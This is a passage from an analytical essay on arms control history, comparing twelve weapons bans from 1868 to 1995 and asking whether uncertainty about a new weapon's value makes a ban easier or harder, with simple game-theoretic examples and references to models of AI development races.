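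Expanding bullets fit the definition of an early ban only loosely, because British troops had already fired them in India and Sudan. The metal jacket leaves the tip uncovered, so the bullet flattens inside the body. The soft lead bullets of earlier decades also tended to expand on impact, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies.

The British army believed that its new small-calibre rifle did not reliably stop a charging man, and called the expanding bullet indispensable in colonial wars. Few other armies used the bullet, and only Britain and the United States voted against banning it. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) describes the ban as the product of both moral revulsion and military interest, since the other governments could claim an achievement while giving up very little.

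The delegates knew less about this bullet than they could have learned from a test. Much of the medical evidence came from Paul von Bruns, a German professor who had fired bullets into animal carcasses. The surgeon Alexander Ogston objected that von Bruns had used soft-nosed Mauser bullets made in Germany, which were too unlike the British ones to settle anything. Crozier, the American who had asked for a time limit on the balloon ban, complained that the conference was condemning the British bullet without proof.

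Britain went back to an ordinary bullet for the Boer War, which began that October. By the time it accepted the ban on expanding bullets in 1907, it had dropped all plans to use them in combat. The claim that they were "indispensable" therefore looks exaggerated, but the evidence is not conclusive. The army had said it needed the bullet against a different enemy, and public disgust had made it politically difficult to use whatever its merits. In 1907 Britain's military delegates still feared meeting an enemy who had it, and advised signing only if everyone else did. Some disagreement remains about the military value of expanding bullets. Chas cites American soldiers who complained that their standard bullet was ineffective at close range, but also a Pentagon manual that attributes the rarity of expanding bullets in war to safety problems and possible malfunctions.

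The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 is the hardest case to score. It covers only techniques whose effects are widespread, lasting or severe. Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success, but armies had tried little beyond cloud seeding, and governments can easily keep a ban on something nobody knows how to do, such as causing an earthquake. We also cannot tell from the treaty what its signatories thought techniques other than cloud seeding would be worth.

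### Twelve cases

The table compares what decision-makers expected of each weapon with how it turned out. If governments made several mistakes, it records the largest. "None shown" means that the evidence does not establish a misjudgment, though there may have been one.

| Weapon and talks | Expected value | Realised value | Error | Effect of the error on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Little against soldiers | Some against aircraft and vehicles | Too low | Later weakened it |
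| Gas shells, 1899 | Little or none | Routine by 1918, but not decisive | Too low | Made it easier to pass, then it broke in war |
| Balloons, 1899 | Low for now, unknown later | Low until airships could steer | None shown | – |
| Submarines, 1899 | Useful for defending coasts | Nearly defeated Britain | Too low | None, the ban failed anyway |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Indispensable to Britain, small to others | Britain managed without them | Too high (Britain) | Kept Britain out until 1907 |
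| Airships and aeroplanes, 1907 | High in France | Widely used by 1918 | None shown | – |
| Bombers, 1932–34 | 50 casualties per ton | 15 to 20 per ton in large cities | Too high | Increased demand for it, but made terms harder to agree |
| Missile defence in space, 1986 | Very high for both leaders | No interceptors in orbit by 1993 | Too high | Blocked a wider deal, then delayed missile cuts |
| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | High, with an American lead | High, but more useful on large Soviet missiles | Wrong about who would gain | Helped to block it |
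| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in Washington | Unknown in a major war | None shown | – |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Unclear | Unknown | None shown | – |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Unknown in war | None shown | – |

Governments misjudged seven of the twelve weapons. They underestimated the value of three, overestimated the value of three others, and were mainly wrong about who would gain from the seventh.

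At least five of these codings are disputable. The delegates of 1868 judged the explosive bullet correctly as a weapon against men, and they could hardly have foreseen the aeroplane, which first flew 35 years later. British officials may have been right about expanding bullets in the colonial wars they had in mind. Gas shells are harder to code. Fisher was wrong to doubt that anyone would develop them, but a government that expected little from gas was nearly right, because it gave neither side much of an advantage once armies had masks.

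Other codings may be too lenient. The US government may have underestimated biological weapons, given the results of the American field trials and the size of the Soviet programme. If governments believed the grander predictions of 1907 about air warships, the airship should count as an overestimate.

| | First count | Most favourable to governments | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3 | 1 | 4 |
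| Too high | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong about who would gain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None shown | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The number of misjudgments therefore ranges from four to nine, depending on five debatable decisions. Neither direction is clearly more common in any of the three counts.

The errors also changed fewer outcomes than their size would suggest. The submarine ban would probably have failed even if everyone had foreseen the war on merchant shipping, and the Geneva talks faced obstacles besides the casualty forecasts. Two overestimates had the clearest effects. Britain's high opinion of expanding bullets kept it out of the ban on them for eight years, and the overestimate of missile defence delayed agreements on cutting missiles, though by less than three years.

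### The cases that are missing

These dozen cases cannot show how often states misjudged a weapon's value, because they were not chosen at random and because historians write more about governments that were badly wrong than about those that were roughly right.

Scharre and Lamberth's longer list has 44 entries, from poisoned arrows in ancient India to cluster munitions. It omits the bomber talks at Geneva, missile defence in space and multiple warheads. Without those three cases, the table above would show four errors in nine cases (three underestimates and one overestimate), and governments would seem to have a habit of underestimating new weapons. One could just as easily add a case in which they judged well, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The longer list cannot show how often governments misjudged, or in which direction, because it records whether restraint held and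 not what they had expected.

A more serious gap is the talks that never began. Scharre and Lamberth point out that arms control is the exception, and that states mostly compete in military technology without agreed limits. Nobody called a conference to ban radar, for example. A government that expects a great deal from a weapon has good reason to keep it off the agenda, so the weapons that reach a conference are probably those from which the major powers expect less. An estimate that starts near zero cannot turn out much too high. Some of the underestimates in the table may therefore reflect how weapons reach the agenda rather than general pessimism about new technology.

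Governments also hide their estimates. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026), an article on how treaties cope with new technology, argues that even the most advanced states misjudge where technology is going, and that some withhold what they know. These states may press for treaty language that leaves out a technology they expect to benefit from. Canfil says the United States did this in Cold War talks and Russia did it with the novichok nerve agents. A historian relying on speeches would then conclude that a government expected little from a weapon when it privately expected a lot. Internal records, such as the Admiralty's memorandum on submarines, the British Cabinet papers on bombers and the American minutes on biological weapons, reduce this risk. Soviet expectations in the biological weapons talks are much harder to determine.

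### Forecasts that researchers have graded

Researchers who study forecasting can avoid some of these problems by grading every prediction in a fixed set. Kott and Perconti did this with the 81 predictions from the 1990s. The average score of 0.76 is based on 637 assessments, with four to ten scientists judging each prediction. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than the average, and gave special weight to those who knew the field best.

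They also used two looser measures. By their count, 66 of the 81 statements (81 percent) were at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and still had funding. The second standard is generous because a prediction can meet it even if nobody has yet built the system it described.

Predictions about information technologies were more accurate than predictions about physical effects, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.65. Among information technologies, sensing scored 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and command and control 0.81. Among physical effects, weapons fired at targets out of sight scored 0.75, protection 0.67, vehicles and aircraft 0.66, and weapons fired at visible targets 0.50. Of the 38 predictions about information technologies, 36 were at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical effects. A gap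 this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if the predictions were independent, but all of them came from five publications.

The list of statements gives some reasons to treat the scores with caution. It includes the prediction that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, which was an easy prediction to make in the 1990s. Other predictions contradict each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an airborne laser able to destroy aircraft. Forecasters also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. These two disagreements account for four of the nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets, so the low score in that category is partly due to contradictory predictions that could not all be right.

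Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". This made the forecasts easier to grade but discarded the odds and doubts a negotiator would most want to know. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

Earlier studies reached very different figures. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts succeeded over periods of up to ten years, and only 14 percent over longer periods. Much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1996 about 2020 would have had to come true between about 2013 and 2027.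 Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, so they would count the forecast as correct even if the system had appeared in 2001. People seem to be much better at predicting what will be built than at predicting when it will be built.

Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields even before the 1990s. Albright (2002), also cited by Kott and Perconti, reviewed predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50 percent in all other fields. He thought this was because computing and communications were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in accuracy but thought the reasons for it "far from obvious".

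### Whether it will exist and whether it will matter

These studies mostly test predictions of whether a technology would exist, while a negotiator also has to know whether it would matter. The narrower question makes sense for someone managing a research budget, who wants a working device ready in case of war. The publications that Kott and Perconti used also contained predictions about how armies would fight in 2020. Kott and Perconti considered many of these exceptionally prescient but did not grade them.

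Only two of the seven misjudgments in the table were mainly about the narrower question of whether a device would exist: Fisher's doubt that anyone would develop gas shells, and Reagan and Gorbachev's belief in a missile shield. In the other five cases, the weapon already existed or worked broadly as its designers had promised. Governments were wrong about what forces would use it against (explosive bullets, submarines), how much harm it would do (bombers), how badly an army needed it (expanding bullets), or whose missiles it suited best (multiple warheads). A forecaster could have been right about all five by Kott and Perconti's measure and still have advised a government badly.

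Suppose a forecaster has a 76 percent chance of being right about whether a device will work, and an 80 percent chance of being right about each of the other five estimates that determine its value, such as countermeasures and cost. If the errors are independent, he has only about a 25 percent chance of getting all six right. The 80 percent figure is invented, and in practice some errors would cancel out, but a forecaster who is good at predicting technology can still easily misjudge a weapon.

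The historical cases do not suggest a simple correction. An official who halved every estimate of a new weapon's value would have improved the bomber forecasts of the 1930s but worsened the submarine forecasts of 1899. The graded forecasts also do not help with weapons and uses that nobody predicted, although Kott and Perconti consider missing a technology as serious as making a false prediction. Treaty drafters have the same difficulty because they cannot write a rule for a use they have not thought of.

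Forecasters' better record on information technology is evidence that they can often tell which sensors and networks engineers will be able to build. That record could easily mislead a negotiator, because neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti tested whether anyone had foreseen how useful those systems would be against an enemy trying to jam them.

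## The argument that uncertainty makes a ban easier

Governments' poor record at judging new weapons can serve as an argument for banning weapons early. The argument has four premises. Before a weapon matures, no state knows who will gain from it, few careers and budgets depend on it, and states have little to give up. A rule that is already in place will also shape what states choose later, when they know more. If all this is true, states may be able to agree now to ban a weapon that they would quarrel over in ten years.

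The argument depends mostly on its premise about who will gain. Someone who rejects that premise can still think that states give up little by agreeing to a ban early, but no longer has the main reason to expect every state to want one.

### The veil of uncertainty

The argument comes from constitutional theory. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan considered people who choose rules that will bind them for a long time. A voter deciding on next year's tax knows roughly what he will pay. If he is choosing a rule for all future taxes, he does not know whether he will be rich or poor when it applies, so he has reason to pick one he could live with either way. Brennan and Buchanan called this condition, in which no party knows whether a rule will help or hurt it, the veil of uncertainty. It is supposed to be a fact about real people, unlike the philosopher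 John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people imagine that they do not know who they are.

Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, applied the idea to international bargaining in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989). He argued that governments setting up a new regime seldom know how it will affect them over its lifetime, and that this makes it easier to settle on terms they all consider fair. The uncertainty should be greater for broad and lasting rules. A five-year ban leaves less in doubt than a permanent one, so a time limit, whatever its other advantages, reduces the uncertainty that helps governments agree.

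Young had fisheries and pollution in mind, where a government that guesses wrong does not risk losing a war. The higher stakes in arms control make a government less willing to gamble on an arms race, but also more afraid of keeping to a ban while its rival breaks it.

### Two states and one weapon

Suppose one of two states will gain 10 from a weapon and the other will lose 10. Arming also reduces each state's payoff by 3, whoever wins. If both keep a ban, each gets 0. A state that thinks its chance of winning is *p* expects 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 3 = 20*p* − 13 from arming.

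| State's estimate of its own chance | Expected result of arming | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | Ban |
| 65% | 0 | Indifferent |
| 80% | +3 | Arming |
| 100% | +7 | Arming |

If each state has an even chance of coming out ahead, both prefer the ban out of self-interest alone. The uncertainty need not be complete. A state that puts its chances at 60 percent still does better by signing, but one that puts them above 65 percent refuses.

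If each state thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, both refuse the ban. At least one of them must be wrong, and together they will lose 6. Nobody knows the winner in this case either, so not knowing makes a ban easier only if it leads governments to doubt their own chances.

Once both states know who will win, the winner gains 7 by leaving the ban. It will stay only if it would lose something worth more than 7 by leaving, such as allies or trade.

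A ban is easier to agree on when both sides recognise that their chances are unequal than when both are overconfident. A state with a 70 percent chance expects to gain 1 from arming, while its rival expects to lose 7. The rival could offer a concession worth 2 on some other matter, and both would then prefer the ban. This bargain is possible whenever the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 130 percent. If each put its chances at 80 percent, both would want a concession. *The IAEA Solution* analyses the reverse deal, in which the laggard renounces a technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of pre-eminence are high, that deal's success depends on how far the laggard is behind.

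Whether a state signs a ban also depends on how much is at stake. If one state gains 20 from the weapon and the other loses 20, a state refuses once it puts its chance of being the winner above 57.5 percent. If the stake is 5, it signs at any chance up to 80 percent, and if the stake is 3 or less, no state has a reason to refuse. A ban on a weapon from which governments expect little therefore hardly depends on uncertainty about who would gain.

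But uncertainty about the size of the prize does not have the same effect as uncertainty about the winner. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. The average is still 10, so a state with an even chance of winning still expects to lose 3, while a state certain to win expects to gain 7 and still wants to leave. Mahan complained in 1899 that nobody could tell whether gas would be decisive. That was uncertainty about the size of the prize, and it gave no state a reason to think it might lose.

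### What the race models measure

Several formal models describe how rivals act when they know little about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, and at an enmity of 1 the team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

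The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams. The range is the highest capability a team can have, on a scale where giving up all precautions is worth 1 unit of capability.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. A team that knows neither team's capability, not even its own, cannot tell whether it is in either position, so total ignorance is always safest in the model. Armstrong and colleagues think AI developers are in roughly that situation, because they know what staff and money they have but not how hard the task is.

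*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the stronger state does not always win. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners on safety. The added risk from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory very likely. In less decisive races, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

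Both models measure how carelessly rivals behave in a race already under way. Neither includes a vote on a ban, and a more dangerous race might even make the rivals more eager to end it.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues collect are also mixed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far the programme had progressed, and none raced to match it. In the late 1950s, however, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

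The calculation in the two-state example implies that a state that fears it is behind should welcome a ban. Americans had the same fear in 1957, but no reliable ban was available, so the fear led them to build weapons instead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closer to modelling a ban. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. They conclude that moderate "technological uncertainty" makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions.

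The text describes this uncertainty, written σ, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but the equations in the appendix give it a different meaning. If both states pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. The laggard wins the rest of the time, so the model has no outcome in which superintelligence proves impossible. A larger σ makes a lead count for less. The value of winning is a separate quantity, W, which both states know. So σ measures doubt about who will win, which is the kind the argument for early bans depends on.

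Even so, the veil explains less of the result than it seems to. When the two states are equally capable, their odds are even whatever σ is, but σ still affects how much a state gains by racing while its rival pauses. Racing raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2. If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable at the lower σ only when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At the higher σ, 0.76 times is enough. Pausing becomes easier because racing improves a state's chance of winning by less, while both states remain as sure of where they stand as before.

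A pause in this model also differs from a ban, because if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, but safely. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about which state is ahead for future work, and guess that this uncertainty would make a moratorium easier.

A ban does require each side to know whether its rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and the model may also apply to states. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection is not always better, because when the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

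Negotiators might therefore want rivals to know whether work has stopped but not how advanced it was. However, inspectors can hardly report whether the work has stopped without learning how far it had got.

### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

Some American advisers tried to stop a weapon before anyone knew whether it would work. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who sat on the committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that all nations pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought instruments outside a country could probably detect a test there, so the pledge would not need inspectors. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that this amounted to a test ban, and that nobody presented it to President Truman as an option. In January 1950 Truman asked whether the Russians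 could build the bomb. When his advisers nodded, he said the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

At the time nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, or even whether it was possible. A design breakthrough came in 1951, and the government scheduled a test in the Pacific for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of five consultants on disarmament, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. The following month its members agreed to recommend postponing the test.

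The panel mainly argued that the test could not be undone. A success would prove to Soviet scientists that such a bomb was possible, give them an urgent reason to build one, and scatter debris that might hold clues to the design. A mutual ban on tests would leave both sides unsure whether the weapon worked, and each could check from a distance whether the other had tested. The United States had enough of a lead in atomic bombs to take the risk of waiting. The test was planned for three days before the election, and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, added that an outgoing government should not commit its successor to a more dangerous world.

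The consultants, however, thought they could tell who would gain, so they were not behind a veil of uncertainty. They expected it would probably be the Soviet Union, because the United States and its allies had more targets suitable for such a large bomb and because Soviet engineers could get more destruction out of their smaller supply of nuclear material. Postponement would have left it unknown whether the device worked, but the panel recommended it partly because of this view about who would benefit if it did.

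Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff and attended the 6 May meeting recorded in the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), made the main case against postponement. He argued that if a test ban favoured the United States, the Soviet Union would use it to catch up and then break it. Detection from outside might not always work, and Moscow would never accept inspectors. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet Union into agreeing to disarm. Nitze and the panel made opposite estimates of relative advantage, but neither thought the question too uncertain to answer.

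Bush took the idea to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. By Bundy's account, Acheson would not try to change the plan because he thought its technical and political momentum was irresistible, and Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right. In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the proposal at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw it. The test went ahead on schedule and obliterated the island where it took place. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

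Nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and Bundy did not claim that he would have, so the episode cannot prove that a ban was attainable. But it shows that uncertainty about whether a weapon works is not enough to make a proposal reach the president.

### Early lobbies and the price of waiting

The hydrogen bomb had committed supporters long before it existed. Edward Teller spent nearly all of the last year of the Second World War working on it while most of his colleagues at Los Alamos were building the atomic bomb. He later lobbied successfully for a new weapons laboratory, which opened two months before the hydrogen bomb was tested (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb counted against him when the government withdrew his security clearance.

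Other scientists were less settled in their views. Fermi recommended work on the hydrogen bomb in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, favoured it from 1947 and opposed it again in 1949. Before a weapon works, its critics may still be making up their minds, while its few believers have already committed their careers to it. The argument also assumes that little depends on an immature weapon. That was true of gas shells in 1899 but not of missile defence in space, on which the United States spent billions without putting an interceptor in orbit.

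The claim that a ban is easier to reach early on is more plausible, because the more a state has already spent on a weapon, the less it has to spend to finish it. In the two-state example, suppose a state has spent 2 of the 3 that arming costs. It now refuses a ban if it puts its chance above 55 percent, whereas before spending anything it would have signed at any chance up to 65 percent.

In 1952, waiting would have done little immediate military harm. The device weighed about 80 tons and was useless as a weapon, and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the arsenal. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet test and still had time to catch up. Bundy found this convincing as engineering but not as politics, because no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough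 after choosing to stay out of the race, a danger that did not depend on the weapon's military value.

### When one state starts ahead

Rivals seldom start out equal. When the United States led in multiple warheads in 1969, it made no serious attempt to ban them. The likely winner in the two-state example also refuses a ban. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the opposite result for a pause, because a pause preserves the frontrunner's lead while a ban makes it worthless. With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the frontrunner would join a pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing the race. The laggard would join only if a catastrophe were about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Raising σ to 0.2 reduces the laggard's figure to about 1.6, so uncertainty helps most in persuading the laggard, the more reluctant of the two.

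*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards are the reckless ones. Volunteers raced in pairs. A safe move advanced them one step, and an unsafe move advanced them a step and a half but risked a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers had not planned to test it and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. They had expected the level of risk and the players' attitudes to risk to matter, but found no significant effect of either. A stronger result was that the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. All these results come from volunteers playing for small sums, so they are weak evidence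 of how defence ministries would behave.

Hostility also affects whether a laggard uses a risky technology. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, one that is only moderately hostile does not do so unless it catches up with the leader.

Mutual optimism would be worse for a ban than an acknowledged lead, because no concession could satisfy both sides. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that rivals can read the same uncertainty differently, so that one side's hedging looks like aggression to the other. But clear cases of mutual optimism are hard to find in the earlier negotiations. In 1899 the Dutch and the British agreed that submarines would help weaker navies, and in 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev both believed that a missile shield would favour the United States. Nitze was optimistic about the hydrogen bomb, and Soviet accounts give no sign of hesitation, but the Soviet government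 could have pressed ahead out of fear as easily as out of confidence.

### Bans that outlive the uncertainty

An early ban lasts only if states still accept it after they learn what the weapon is worth. The two-state example predicts that a state that turns out to gain from the weapon will reject the ban, as France did in 1907 when it had good airships and refused to renew the balloon ban. Japan abstained that year for a different reason: it would not bind itself while its strongest rivals stayed free.

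The gas declaration of 1899 met the argument's conditions almost perfectly. Nobody had a gas shell, no industry depended on one, and states sacrificed nothing by renouncing them. The declaration still collapsed once armies had learned to use gas. There is little sign that anyone badly wanted gas shells before 1915, so the rule's survival until then is weak evidence for early bans.

The bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers have stayed in force longer, although the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban. But governments expected little military value from either weapon, and when states expect little enough from a weapon, they will sign a ban even if they know who would gain from the weapon. In none of the twelve cases did states clearly adopt a ban because they did not know who would gain, and then keep it after learning that the weapon was valuable.

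## The argument that uncertainty makes a ban harder

Mahan voted against the gas ban of 1899 partly because nobody knew what gas shells would do. If the veil of uncertainty makes agreement easier, he should have found it easy to agree, since he had no idea who would gain from the shells. His vote fits an opposing argument, that uncertainty makes a ban harder. This argument has four premises: states keep options whose value they cannot estimate, they fear that a rival will secretly succeed in developing the weapon, few people campaign against an injury nobody has yet suffered, and diplomats cannot write a precise ban on a weapon nobody can describe.

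The fear of secret success is reasonable. A government can count a rival's battleships, but before a weapon matures there may be nothing to count except laboratories, and many of those also do civilian work. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in such laboratories. Doubt about the weapon's value makes the fear worse. American officials could accept a treaty without inspectors because they thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. If they had seen a one-in-twenty chance of a Soviet success that would mean a loss of 100 for the United States, the risk would have weighed as much as a certain loss of 5.

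The lack of victims is also a real obstacle, though campaigners can work around it. Between 2010 and 2013, UN investigators and human rights groups called for urgent limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but governments responded slowly. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) suggests that a lack of public outrage may explain this, since the systems then in service had raised no great legal or ethical alarm. Opponents of blinding lasers faced the same difficulty and invoked the memory of gassed soldiers.

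### Watts's criteria and the untried weapon

Watts lists six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. He thinks effectiveness may matter most, and he distinguishes two kinds. A weapon may let an army reach enemies it could not reach before, or it may be able to win a war outright. Incendiary weapons cause terrible suffering, but states have restricted their use only near civilians, because fire reaches soldiers in bunkers and trenches as few other weapons can. By the same reasoning, Watts expects states to resist limits on any new means of delivery, as they did with aircraft and submarines.

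A weapon's novelty has sometimes helped efforts to limit it and sometimes hindered them. States accepted early limits on gas, biological weapons and bombing from the air, but resisted early limits on nuclear weapons, submarines and blinding lasers. Watts thought that by 2015 most governments preferred to wait and see. There is clearer evidence that states have been somewhat more willing to ban weapons they have not yet fielded. Once a weapon is widely deployed, they may accept rules on its use but seldom a ban. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and took decades to produce treaties, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

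An immature weapon therefore does well on the criterion of deployment, while its effectiveness is unknown. Watts (2016) later applied his criteria to such a case in *Autonomous weapons*. He found some traits that favoured regulation, but concluded that those working against it prevailed, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness". He thought it unlikely that states would soon agree to a pre-emptive ban.

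This seems to conflict with his earlier article, in which he wrote that weapons of minimal or questionable effectiveness had often been easy to regulate. One way to reconcile the two claims is to separate doubt based on experience from doubt about an untried weapon. His main example of a doubtful weapon is gas after 1918, which armies had used for more than three years without winning the war with it. A government can give up a weapon after such experience, but it can still hope that an untried one will prove effective.

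But the gas shells of 1899 were untried as well, and nearly every state at the conference renounced them. The outcome seems to depend on what governments guess when they have no evidence. Fisher guessed that gas shells would never exist. Governments looking at autonomous weapons in 2016 could see working drones and missiles, and could easily guess that the new weapons would have high military value. If they did, the resistance that Watts predicted came from that existing expectation, which uncertainty failed to remove, rather than from uncertainty itself.

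### Weapons that nobody could name

The difficulty of definition was clearest in 1975, when the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to support a treaty banning all new types of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet draft left the parties to decide later which weapons it would cover. Western governments objected that nobody could verify a ban on unnamed weapons or know what research it would forbid. They preferred to negotiate about particular weapons as they emerged.

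The objection was sound as a point about drafting, because a government cannot instruct its laboratories to avoid something it cannot describe. Western diplomats also had better grounds for insisting on verification than they knew, because Moscow was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in secret. But under their alternative, negotiators would have to wait until they could identify a weapon, and by then some state would probably have begun to build it and would have engineers and officers who wanted to keep it.

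Moscow revised its draft in 1977 and added examples, including weapons that would injure people with particle beams or very low-pitched sound. Two years later the superpowers proposed a joint outline for a treaty on one named type, radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Naming the weapon solved the problem of definition, but the talks stalled without producing a treaty, in part because Sweden and others wanted it to cover attacks on nuclear power stations as well.

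The Western preference for waiting runs into a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change it easily but cannot yet tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge was thinking mainly of civilian technologies, such as lead in petrol. Weapons add another obstacle, because a state that wants to stop also has to persuade its enemies to stop.

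The dilemma identifies two ways to fail but does not establish which is worse, so it supports neither side in the argument over early bans. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The question is then whether a mistaken ban or a mistaken failure to ban is easier to undo.

### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the idea to argue for caution about developing wild land, because a government that waits can still build later but cannot restore the wilderness once it has built. States tend to use the idea to argue against restraint, treating a weapons ban as the irreversible step and saying that refusing it keeps their options open.

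Suppose a weapon has a 70 percent chance of leaving a state worse off by 2 units, because its rivals acquire the weapon too and everyone is less safe, and a 30 percent chance of leaving the state better off by 5. Without a ban, the state can expect to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1. A permanent ban is worth 0, so the state narrowly refuses it. The state would have signed if it had put the chance of success at 28 percent, a difference too small for any weapons forecaster to detect.

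Now suppose the ban comes up for review after five years, when the state will know whether the weapon is harmful or useful. The state keeps the ban if the weapon is harmful. If the weapon is useful, the state ends the ban and gets it five years late, a loss of 1.

| Policy | Weapon proves harmful (70%) | Weapon proves useful (30%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | −2 | +5 | 0.1 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
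| Ban with a review after five years | 0 | +4 | 1.2 |

The temporary ban is worth twelve times as much to the state as no ban, and it remains the better choice as long as the chance of success is below two thirds. The same argument supports Crozier's five-year ban on bombing from balloons, although he did not have figures like these.

The weakness is that the ban lapses when the weapon proves useful. It does some good in the other 70 percent of cases, by stopping rivals from burdening one another with a weapon that benefits none of them. But a useful weapon may also blind, burn or suffocate people, and anyone who wanted the ban to prevent this loses it when armies most want to use the weapon.

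The figure of 1.2 also depends on the state learning something during the five years. If the ban stops all research, the state will know no more at the review than at the start. Ending the ban would then be worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2, so the state would keep it, and the temporary ban would be worth 0, like the permanent one. The balloon declaration avoided this problem because it forbade dropping projectiles but left engineers free to improve airships. But research permitted under a ban also brings every party closer to having the weapon when the ban ends.

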